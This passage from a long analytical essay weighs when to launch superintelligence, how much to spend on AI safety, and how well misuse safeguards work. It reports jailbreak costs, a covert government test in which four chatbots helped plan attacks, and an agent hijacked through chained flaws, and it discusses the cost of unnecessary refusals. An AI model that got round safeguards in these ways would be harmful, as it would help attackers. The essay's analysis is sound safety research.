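This calculation assumes that the risk falls over time. But if developers make the system more capable while safety researchers work on it, *P* could rise. The rate *k* is then the rate at which safety work lowers the risk minus the rate at which growing capability raises it. If these are 10% and 4% a year, *k* is 6% and the threshold rises from 19% to about 29%.

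If capability adds risk faster than safety work removes it, *k* is negative. More people then die during the wait, and the eventual launch becomes more dangerous. The rule favours launching immediately if the risk is below 97%, and never launching if it is above. This is a strange result when safeguards are falling behind capability, and it follows from assuming that nobody can control how fast capability grows. If a pause stopped capability growth but let safety work continue, *k* would become positive again, and waiting might be worthwhile. So anyone who uses the model to argue for speed has to explain why such a pause is impossible.

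Bostrom expects safety progress to speed up once a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers could study that system and use it in their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first few months and 25% for the following year, then more slowly, so it roughly halves in the first 16 months. Under most of his assumptions, the best policy is to pause for a few months to a few years between building the system and deploying it widely. In many scenarios, it also makes sense to build the system sooner.

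Bostrom assumes the burst of safety progress, giving reasons for it but no measurements. The plan also requires someone to be able to pause at the critical moment. A leading company could pause until its competitors caught up, but Bostrom thinks any such lead is only a few months, too short for much of the benefit he describes. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do harm, for example by driving the work underground or into the military.

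### How much the assumptions matter

The 97% cut-off assumes that a year of life a thousand years from now is as valuable as next year. For someone who discounts future years by 3% annually, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today and the 40 years are worth about 18, so the cut-off falls to 44%. With the same discounting, it rises to about 72% if life after the launch is twice as good.

Many people would also refuse a gamble that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even with a small bonus, because they value the first extra decades more than later ones. Bostrom includes a fairly mild version of this preference, based on research in health economics. Combined with the discount rate and a doubled quality of life, it leads to a wait of 8.4 years when the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, which still leaves a risk of about 21% at launch.

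He concludes that such changes don't overturn his basic result. His tables support this when safety progress is fast. If the risk starts at 50% and halves every year, the best wait is 3.9 years with or without the 3% discount rate. But when progress is slow and the same risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best policy from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Whether people should hurry therefore depends on how quickly safeguards improve, which is an input to the model.

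The best length of wait also depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. If people could expect another 80 years of life instead of 40, they would lose less by waiting. In the earlier example, the best wait would increase from about 7 years to 13, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify much longer delays, though he thinks such treatments are unlikely to come soon. Weaker AI systems might help to develop them. If Amodei is right that AI could speed up biology dramatically, the case for waiting depends heavily on whether that requires the most dangerous systems.

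### How economists weigh wealth against survival

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

Suppose growth would otherwise be 2% a year, 1% of people die each year, people discount the future by another 1% a year, and a year of life is worth six times what a person consumes in it. If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar (*logarithmic utility*), the break-even risk is about 36%, but it drops to about 2% if doubling consumption cuts that value to an eighth. In the second case, a person who already has enough to eat and a comfortable home gains little from becoming fifty times richer and has a lot to lose.

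If AI also halves the death rate, the more cautious person's break-even risk rises from 2% to about 26%. An extra year of life is another year in which to enjoy everything else, so it doesn't lose value the way a fifth television does. Looking back at his earlier results in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) calls it surprising that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality.

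Bostrom and Jones therefore both find that the strongest selfish reason to accept a high risk is the chance to live much longer. Longer life is also among the least certain of the promised benefits, because treatments for ageing take so long to test. If advanced AI made people rich and cured some diseases but left ageing alone, the risk worth taking would be far below 97%, and for a cautious person it could be a few per cent.

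### Spending money to reduce the risk

Jones (2025) assumes that people will build advanced AI and asks how much they should spend on making it safer. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. He also cites the Covid pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

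A large benefit doesn't justify spending money that achieves nothing. Jones therefore multiplies the value of life by the size of the risk and by how much spending reduces it. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, the best amount satisfies

*s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life*

He suggests three cautious inputs: 1% more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level, the risk is 1%, and a life is worth 180 times a person's annual consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8% of GDP.

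Jones's full model has a higher baseline, in which the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It assumes that half the risk is unavoidable at any price, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Since nobody knows these values, Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them, and it averaged 8.1% across all of them. These figures don't count future generations; if people also cared about a future population the size of today's, the baseline would rise to 29.5%.

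One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. Jones doesn't estimate current spending on AI safety, but he thinks society is very likely spending too little. That seems right if his assumptions about effectiveness are roughly correct, because current spending is probably far below $290 billion.

The weakest part of Jones's calculation is its assumption about how effectively spending reduces the risk. In a third of his simulations, the best amount to spend was zero, usually because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. The best amount would also be zero if spending were only a fifth as effective as in his baseline. Spending could fall short of that baseline because there may be too few capable researchers to hire or too few promising ideas to fund. The calculation therefore supports finding out what money can achieve more strongly than it supports spending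 15.8% of GDP immediately.

Where money does help, it eases the trade-off in Bostrom's model. If more funding doubled the yearly fall in risk from 10% to 20%, the best wait in the earlier example would shrink from 7.3 years to 6.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to 10%. People would get the benefits sooner and more safely, which changing the launch date alone cannot achieve.

### Can faster growth make the world safer?

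Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell raise the possibility in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that faster growth could lower the total risk. As Jones summarises their argument, humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to threaten its own survival but not yet rich enough to spend adequately on protection. People spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Faster growth could therefore end the dangerous period sooner.

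Faster growth can reduce the total risk of extinction by shortening the dangerous period, provided it doesn't raise the yearly risk too much. For example, if the period lasts 40 years and the risk is 0.5% a year, the total risk is about 18%. If growth is twice as fast and the period lasts only 20 years, the total falls to just under 10%. Faster growth would still reduce the total risk if it raised the yearly risk to 0.7%, but would increase the total if it raised the yearly risk above about 1%.

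The argument works for dangers that build up with time, such as the yearly chance of nuclear war. It is much weaker for dangers that come with each new invention, since faster growth brings the same inventions sooner. Faster growth can even increase the danger when protection takes a fixed amount of time. The water utilities in the earlier hypothetical needed fourteen months to replace their controllers, and a richer country might not have done it much faster. If AI capabilities arrive in quick succession while defences take years, faster growth could leave people more exposed.

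### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) takes a very different view of delay. It argues that, from an impersonal perspective, even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction. If humanity could survive for a billion years, reducing that risk by one percentage point would add ten million years on average, which is far longer than a delay of a few decades.

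Waiting forever would also be risky, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is dangerous compared with all other threats to human survival, and tends to raise it if AI is not. Binder (2021) modelled this trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

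Adapting the earlier rule for waiting shows why the two views differ so much. On an impersonal view, the harm of waiting is the yearly chance that something else wipes out humanity, rather than the 2.5% of people who die each year. Suppose that chance is 0.1%, and that superintelligence would remove it. Suppose also that, on both views, the risk from superintelligence itself starts at 40% and falls by a tenth each year. On the impersonal view, humanity should then wait about 36 years, until the risk is just under 1%. On the person-affecting view, it should wait about 7 years and accept a risk of 19%.

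Most people probably fall somewhere in between. In the same example, people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations would wait more than 17 years instead of 7, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. Even fairly modest concern for the future therefore undermines much of the case for moving quickly.

Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argue that nearly everyone cares about more than the people now alive. One asks how an elected politician would react if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out happy lives. On the narrowest person-affecting view this would be no great loss, but almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. Bostrom replies that governments act more as if they wanted to help their existing citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. They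 spend much more on present comforts than on nuclear waste or the climate, and they leave debts to their successors. Another participant cites survey research in which people, asked in the most straightforward way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad.

These replies show that people don't treat future generations as equal to themselves, but not that they are indifferent to them. Even some concern for future generations is enough to change the answer substantially. Bostrom defends the exercise more modestly, as an analysis of one part of a complicated ethical view. That seems reasonable, as long as nobody treats the analysis as a complete ethical view.

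### Who gains and who bears the risk?

The models average over people whose interests differ sharply. In the earlier example, where a 40% risk falls by 10% a year, someone with five years left to live would do best with an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left would want to wait nearly 11 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch. He thinks society should move faster if it gives extra weight to the worst off.

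This assumes that the worst off would share in the benefits. Suppose instead that a failed launch would kill everyone, while a successful one would give the 1,400 years to only a tenth of humanity and leave everyone else with their 40. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so the break-even risk would be about 77%. But nine people in ten would face the danger and gain no extra years, so they should reject even a 1% risk. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country or the people behind a successful launch might gain more than others, but he leaves this outside the paper, which is a large omission when arguing that the poor should want to hurry.

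Average life expectancy also doesn't distinguish between risking everyone's life and sacrificing most people for the rest. A 97% chance that everyone dies, with everyone otherwise living for 1,400 years, gives the same average as killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live that long. Most people would find the second option monstrous. For anyone who cares about humanity's future, the first could be even worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom has answered that deliberately killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers are identical, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

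He has also said that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" based on this model. The figure shows only that, under the model's assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy if the risk were below 97%. This is a fair reading of the mathematics, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. But the paper also labels its table of cut-offs "Acceptable AI-risk", so readers could understandably take the cut-offs to be acceptable levels of risk.

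### Consent

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and Häggström admits that may be too much to ask. But he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

Häggström also doubts that the models describe what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. An advocate of the models could reply that people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers it an unattractive kind of paternalism to risk killing people for benefits they haven't asked for.

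Bostrom does consider one preference of this kind, concern for family. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents, and he thinks these roughly cancel out. This answers only part of Häggström's objection, because both groups in the example are already alive. It doesn't cover people who, like Häggström, want humanity to continue after them.

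Bostrom answers a similar criticism about consent by noting that a patient who makes the final decision about surgery can still benefit from an analysis of the risks. The analysis can help whoever decides without settling who that should be. He also expects that the actual decision about AI won't be fully legitimate whatever philosophers recommend, so it is useful to know which decision to push for.

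That is a good defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison leaves out the effect on other people. A patient can refuse an operation without stopping anyone else from having one, whereas a decision about launching superintelligence would apply to all eight billion people. Launching would force the risk on people who refused it, and waiting would deny a possible cure to dying people who wanted to take the chance. Most people judge imposing a deadly risk more harshly than failing to provide a rescue, which favours waiting for broad agreement. However, someone with a year to live may see little difference between the two.

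## How well do the safeguards on AI models work against misuse?

Bostrom and Jones both had to guess how much safety work lowers the danger, but there is some direct evidence on misuse because outsiders have spent years trying to break the safeguards. The best safeguards have become much harder to get past, but skilled testers still manage it, and some popular models are far easier to break than others.

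*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Isabella Duan, Zaheed Kara and colleagues, August 2026), published by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes five practices developers use to prevent extreme misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Developers filter a model's training data, train it further to behave well, monitor how people use it and control who gets access. They also test it before release, which doesn't block misuse directly but shows where the other four practices need work.

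### How each layer works and fails

A model learns most of what it knows from a very large collection of text. Before training starts, developers can filter out documents about weaponising pathogens, for example. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use these techniques, points out that a model can't produce information missing from this text unless someone adds it through later training or supplies it in the conversation. The second exception matters more now that many models can search the web. Changing the filter is also expensive because the developer has to retrain the model from scratch.

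Bengio and colleagues report that filtering training data seems to work better against complex tasks, such as developing weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But nobody can be sure of catching every dangerous document in so much data, and some dangerous knowledge is too useful to remove. For example, the coding knowledge that lets a model help hackers also makes it useful to programmers.

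After the initial training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests. In the usual method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate the model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. Developers also attack the model and train it to resist the attacks that worked. These methods are much cheaper than retraining the model from scratch, but they leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and cover only situations that somebody thought of. In one crowd-sourced study that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants carried out more than 60,000 successful attacks. Later training can also damage good behaviour by accident. Researchers who trained models to write insecure code found that the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects.

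*Classifiers* are separate programs that screen requests and answers, sorting them into harmful and harmless. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes simpler classifiers called probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal activity. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the model, so they can respond quickly to a new attack. Classifiers add to a model's running costs, as Amodei noted. They can also miss the same harmful requests as the model, since a request that gets past one AI system may well get past another.

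Classifiers usually judge one message or conversation, whereas account monitoring can detect patterns that develop over weeks and catch people after the model has answered them. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it, and that experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts. But banned users still have the answers they received, and they can open new accounts unless the company checks identities. Monitoring also requires the company to scan private conversations, almost all of them harmless.

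*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, calls access control the most consequential layer of safeguards because the others depend on it. Anyone who can download a model can switch off its filters. Access control matters most for specialised biological models, which cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request, so their safety depends mainly on controls outside the model.

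Developers test models before release using their own staff and, increasingly, government scientists. OpenAI and Anthropic were already voluntarily giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to unreleased models before the government extended the programme to Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *What we know about US stress tests*. These tests cover only the attacks the testers think of, so a model that passes may still fail against someone more inventive, or against the same testers a month later.

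### What several layers achieve together

The usual name for stacking imperfect layers like slices of Swiss cheese is *defence in depth*. Suppose a harmful request has to get past three layers, and each one misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets through is

*0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001*

or 0.1%. Three mediocre safeguards would then stop 999 attempts in every 1,000.

The calculation depends on the word "independently". If *A*, *B* and *C* stand for the failure of each layer, the general formula is

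*P(all fail) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)*

Suppose a model has three layers of safeguards, and each misses 10% of misuse attempts. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attempts get through all three. But if a request that fools the first layer has a 50% chance of fooling the second, and a request that fools both has an 80% chance of fooling the third, then 4% get through (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8), which is forty times as many. Testing each layer on its own wouldn't reveal this overlap, because each could still miss exactly 10% of all attempts. If all three layers had identical weaknesses, 10% would get through and the second and third would add no protection.

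AI safeguards probably share some weaknesses but not others. A model's refusals and two classifiers may all depend on how somebody words a request, so another classifier might add little. An identity check doesn't depend on wording, so it is more likely to fail for different reasons. An attacker may also find a use for a weakness that looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI discovered in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. CAISI's team first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to attackers, but it then took control of the agent's session about half the time by combining the flaws with a different type of attack.

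Attackers can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of attempts | Layers fail independently | Failures partly correlated | Layers have identical weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 34% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 98% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

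Real attempts aren't independent either. Repeating a failed request a hundred times may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal should succeed more often than the table suggests.

Monitoring helps because it limits the number of attempts. Suppose every blocked attempt has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. In the independent case, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is only about 2%, no matter how many times he tries. In the partly correlated case, it is about 45%. But if he can open new accounts freely, he would need only about 35 to have an even chance of succeeding in the independent case. So a company that lets people sign up with a throwaway email address loses much of the benefit of its other safeguards.

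These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun looking for ways to use tests of safeguards to estimate residual risk, including how well the safeguards work together.

### Are the protections getting better?

Developers' own figures suggest slow progress. Bengio and colleagues compiled success rates for *prompt injection*, attacks that use specially written inputs to get around a model's safeguards, on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. The rates fell slightly, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, so a single-try rate would make the safeguards look much stronger. Prompt injection often involves instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model reads, so these rates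 are only a rough guide to how often users can misuse a model themselves.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found rapid improvement in safeguards against biological misuse. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 advanced systems since late 2023. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of harmful requests, rose 40-fold. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. AISI still found at least one universal jailbreak in every system it tested.

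A 40-fold increase in the time experts need to find a jailbreak is impressive, and it suggests that safeguards have a real effect. But several hours is still less than a working day. The measure also covers only the time it takes to discover a jailbreak. Whoever finds one can reuse it or share it with people who have no skill, until the developer notices and fixes it. Expert time may also matter less in future, because in February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

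Progress has also been uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, a researcher from the British institute said that breaking some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes, while breaking others' took about five hours. He attributed the big improvements to dedicated investment in defenses against a subset of misuse requests. A company can therefore be right that its model has very strong protections against biological misuse, even when users post real examples of the same model producing toxic text.

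*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (Timm et al., 2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the cost for those models is above $14,200. These results are consistent with the institute's finding that every system it tested was breakable, because FAR.AI used publicly documented techniques and tested newer models, while the institute's specialists could develop their own attacks. The strongest models probably now resist publicly documented attacks, but not necessarily new ones developed by a skilled team.

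For society, the weakest widely available model matters more than the average. An attacker who wants help that all four models can give will choose the one that costs $58 to break, not the one that costs $14,200, so making Claude Fable 5 twice as secure would barely affect them. If Grok became as secure as the best two, the attacker's cost would rise to $278. Such improvements can raise the cost only so far, because users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

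Strong safeguards on a single model are still worth having if that model can do something the others can't. Jailbreaks are more serious on the most capable models, so it is fairly good news that the two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's test came from companies that also lead in capability. This advantage will last only until less careful companies build equally capable models.

None of these tests measures how much real harm the safeguards prevent, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds only limited evidence on how well they work in everyday use. A successful jailbreak also doesn't necessarily help an attacker much. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that scientists came forward in April 2026 with chatbot answers that alarmed them, and that one expert compared the protections to a "flimsy wooden fence". Google,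 OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. Experts also said that an attack would still take considerable expertise.

### The US government's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, warned in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system was immune to misuse. In spring 2026, its investigators tried to misuse four consumer chatbots without telling the companies. GAO published the results on 18 November.

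MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that GAO used survey and web-traffic data to select ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to kill many people, and two to a scenario about an attack on the electricity grid meant to cause economic damage. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock*, the versions were Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. All four refused at first, but the investigators obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO has not disclosed its prompts or which chatbot produced which plan.

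GAO judged the attack plans "largely viable" after consulting experts, doing its own research and visiting sites. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that the plans also contained mistakes, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and an attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. The investigators had assembled the plans partly from outside sources and their own experience. GAO assessed whether the information could help someone plan an attack, not whether the attack would work.

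The most important objection, reported in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, was Anthropic's point that GAO had no comparison group working without a chatbot. The test therefore couldn't measure *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with an AI system than with other available tools. A determined person with a search engine and 12 hours might have produced something similar. GAO agreed that a comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope. It also accepted that it had run too few trials for statistical significance and that nobody should use the results to rank the companies.

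OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. It also gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had led to 325 of the responses, and the model refused more often and offered safer alternatives. Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said they had also strengthened their safeguards since the test.

As the companies say, a test of the spring models can't show how well the autumn models are protected. But OpenAI's replay would be weak evidence of improvement even if someone outside the company had verified it. The investigators had developed their requests by trial and error against the older model. If Astra refuses them, it resists those attacks, but a real attacker would change his approach until something worked. A fair comparison would give new investigators another 12 hours with Astra.

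The age of the models is also a limited defence. GAO took more than six months to publish its findings, and by then the companies had replaced the models it tested. Every covert test will have this problem, so if the defence were sufficient, companies could dismiss any bad result. Ordinary people could use these chatbots that spring, so the test shows that the protections on products then on sale failed against determined investigators. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* quotes GAO's further conclusion that misuse is "a growing risk to national and economic security". That may be true, but a single test can't show that the risk is growing.

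The episode also shows why a high refusal rate can be misleading. FedScoop reports that GAO's Kevin Walsh, in a video interview produced by the agency, described a discussion with one of the companies about more than 300 of the prompts. The company said that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something less dangerous than the investigators had asked for. Walsh said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", yet the investigators still got what they wanted. Account monitoring did little to stop them. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the removals were safety measures or errors.

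### Tiered access and the cost to legitimate users

A safeguard that stops attackers will usually stop some legitimate users too. Because legitimate users vastly outnumber attackers, even a very accurate classifier will mostly block innocent requests. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are seriously dangerous, and its classifier blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and only 0.1% of the others. Each day it will block 950 dangerous requests and about 100,000 innocent ones, so about 99% of the requests it blocks will be innocent.

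The people most likely to ask about toxins, pathogens or software flaws are doctors, biologists, students and security staff. According to Business Standard, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that developers should measure unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on a simple test of refusals, but could fail a person in distress who needs sympathy and directions to human help.

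*Tiered access* gives the public a restricted version of a model and gives more to people who can show that they need the riskier functions. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, after rating its hacking ability "Critical" under its safety framework. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. This is close to the arrangement for Heron, the invented model that could attack water pumps. Both let professionals look for flaws without giving every user the same power.

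The success of varying safeguards by user depends on how well the company checks people. SpaceXAI told GAO that it adjusts its moderation to the type of account, and that the paid American accounts the investigators used were lower risk than free or foreign ones. This shows how easily an attacker could qualify for lighter moderation, since a subscription is weak evidence of good intentions. Checking someone's employer and reason for access provides much better evidence, though it doesn't protect against stolen accounts or dishonest employees.

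Stricter checks also exclude more of the people who would benefit. A large security firm can handle the paperwork, but a small hospital's only IT worker may not have the time, and an independent researcher in Nairobi may have no institution to vouch for her. OpenAI and its competitors would also decide who counts as a legitimate scientist or defender. *Position* warns that a government could censor political history using the same methods that keep weapons knowledge out of a model. The paper considers controls on a running model the easiest to modify, while changing the training data takes resources that few organisations have.

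The acceptable level of inconvenience should depend on the field. Few people need detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and a single successful attack could kill a great many, so it makes sense to accept many unnecessary refusals and vet the people who do need it. For this reason, Anthropic's expanded biological safeguards on Claude Opus 5.5, which it also released in September 2026, are easier to defend, even if they frustrate some vaccine researchers. Cybersecurity is harder because thousands of organisations need to find flaws in their own software, and their requests may be identical to an attacker's. If the public version refuses both, the attacker may turn to a less protected model, while the organisation that follows the rules leaves its flaw unrepaired.

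## Does AI give defenders enough of a head start over attackers?

Attackers will eventually get most AI capabilities without safeguards, so a lot depends on how well defenders use the time before then. The *offence-defence balance* is how much a technology helps attackers compared with defenders. AI could shift it either way, because the same program can find a software flaw for a criminal or for the software's owner. Many optimists expect owners to find and fix their flaws first.

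### How the balance changes as both sides invest

People often express the balance between attack and defence as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to overcome defences worth $1 million, the ratio is 3:1, which suggests that $6 million would overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that the ratio may change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border does little good, because an invader can go round it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection.

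They apply the same reasoning to *zero-days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the developers don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers put in enough effort to find *A* of them, and defenders enough to find *D*. Each side finds flaws at random, and defenders repair every flaw they find. As long as neither *A* nor *D* is larger than *N*, the attackers can expect to hold this many zero-days:

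*A × (N − D) / N*

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds five, defenders will on average have repaired half of the five that attackers found, leaving attackers with 2.5. The table shows how many are left as effort grows, first when both sides find equally many flaws and then when defenders find only half as many as attackers. Neither side can find more than ten.

| Attackers' effort | Zero-days if defenders match it | Zero-days if defenders manage half |
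|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

More effort on both sides helps attackers at first, because each side mostly finds flaws the other has missed. Later it helps defenders, because they have repaired nearly all the flaws. Defenders who are half as productive still win eventually, but only after a longer and more dangerous period.

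Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever defenders can block an attack at any point they fully protect and can eventually afford to protect every point. They think defence against drone swarms may meet these conditions, but missile defence probably doesn't.

The model implies that if AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, things could get worse before they get better. But the two sides may use similar AI tools and so find the same flaws, which favours defenders. In the example where each side finds five of ten flaws, attackers would have no zero-days if the two sets were identical. In the long run, defenders also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

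The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that defenders gain little by looking for flaws, since attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. In the model, he is right when software has many flaws and few people are looking for them. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds ten, attackers still have an average of 9.9 of theirs after defenders fix the ones they found. Whether AI favours defenders therefore depends on how many flaws are left, which nobody knows for any large program.

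The model also assumes that defenders make the effort. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations that lag behind in security, points out that attackers gain if they invest and defenders don't. Defenders must then repair the flaws they find. If each side has found all ten flaws but defenders have repaired only 14% of them, attackers can still use 8.6 on average.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

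Some attacks may have no good defence, however much defenders spend. Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* (2019) is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half of global GDP for more than a decade.

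Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, and so far none has destroyed the civilisation that drew it. But nobody knows what is still in the urn, and people can't put an invention back. He imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. In reality, physics happened to make the bomb difficult to build, but people in the 1930s had no way of knowing that it would.

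Bostrom thinks the world is vulnerable because governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everybody condemns, and because states can't reliably solve serious global problems together. He also thinks people's motives vary so widely that a few would use almost any weapon. If a million people could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance of at least one attempt that year would be about 63%.

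Bostrom's hypothesis is an extreme pessimistic case because it supposes that more investment in defence won't solve the problem. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this would mean that attackers could get through even if defenders protected every point. Bostrom doesn't claim to have shown that a technology with this effect exists. He argues that governments shouldn't assume progress will always be safe.

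If he is right, the remaining options are much stronger policing and global governance, perhaps including constant surveillance. But those powers could produce a lasting dictatorship, which might itself be a catastrophe. It would be reckless to create them based on a hypothesis before checking how far ordinary defences can go.

### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), Buterin proposes improving those defences as quickly as possible. Returning to an idea from an essay he published about a year earlier, he argues that people should speed up technology but favour inventions that help people protect themselves over those that help them do harm, and inventions that spread power over those that concentrate it in a small elite. He would like defence to resemble democratic Switzerland rather than a medieval society of lords and castles.

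Buterin lists progress on open-source vaccines, indoor air quality and open-source medical imaging. He also includes Community Notes, which lets users of a social network add corrections to posts, as well as prediction markets and cryptographic methods that let people prove something about their identity without revealing the rest. The *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, describes a one-day summit in November 2024 that covered a similarly broad range, from biological defence to "physical resilience".

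Clean indoor air shows why he would speed up some technologies first. A good ventilation system removes airborne germs whether they come from a laboratory, a terrorist or a colleague with flu. Nobody has to predict which pathogen comes next or identify the attacker, and the system is useless as a weapon. It also helps in an ordinary winter, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

Software security is harder to sort in this way because tools that find flaws help both attackers and defenders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that building AI for defence may also speed up attacks, sometimes in unpredictable ways. Still, some security work, such as developing faster ways to install patches, helps almost nobody but defenders.

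Besides defensive inventions, Buterin suggests making AI's users, deployers and developers legally responsible for harm, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025). He also suggests building a "soft pause" into industrial hardware, which would let the world cut available computing power by 90 to 99% to gain time. The pause fits awkwardly with his dislike of concentrated power, since somebody would have to control it, but it shows that he doesn't expect defensive technology to be ready in every case.

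### The adaptation buffer

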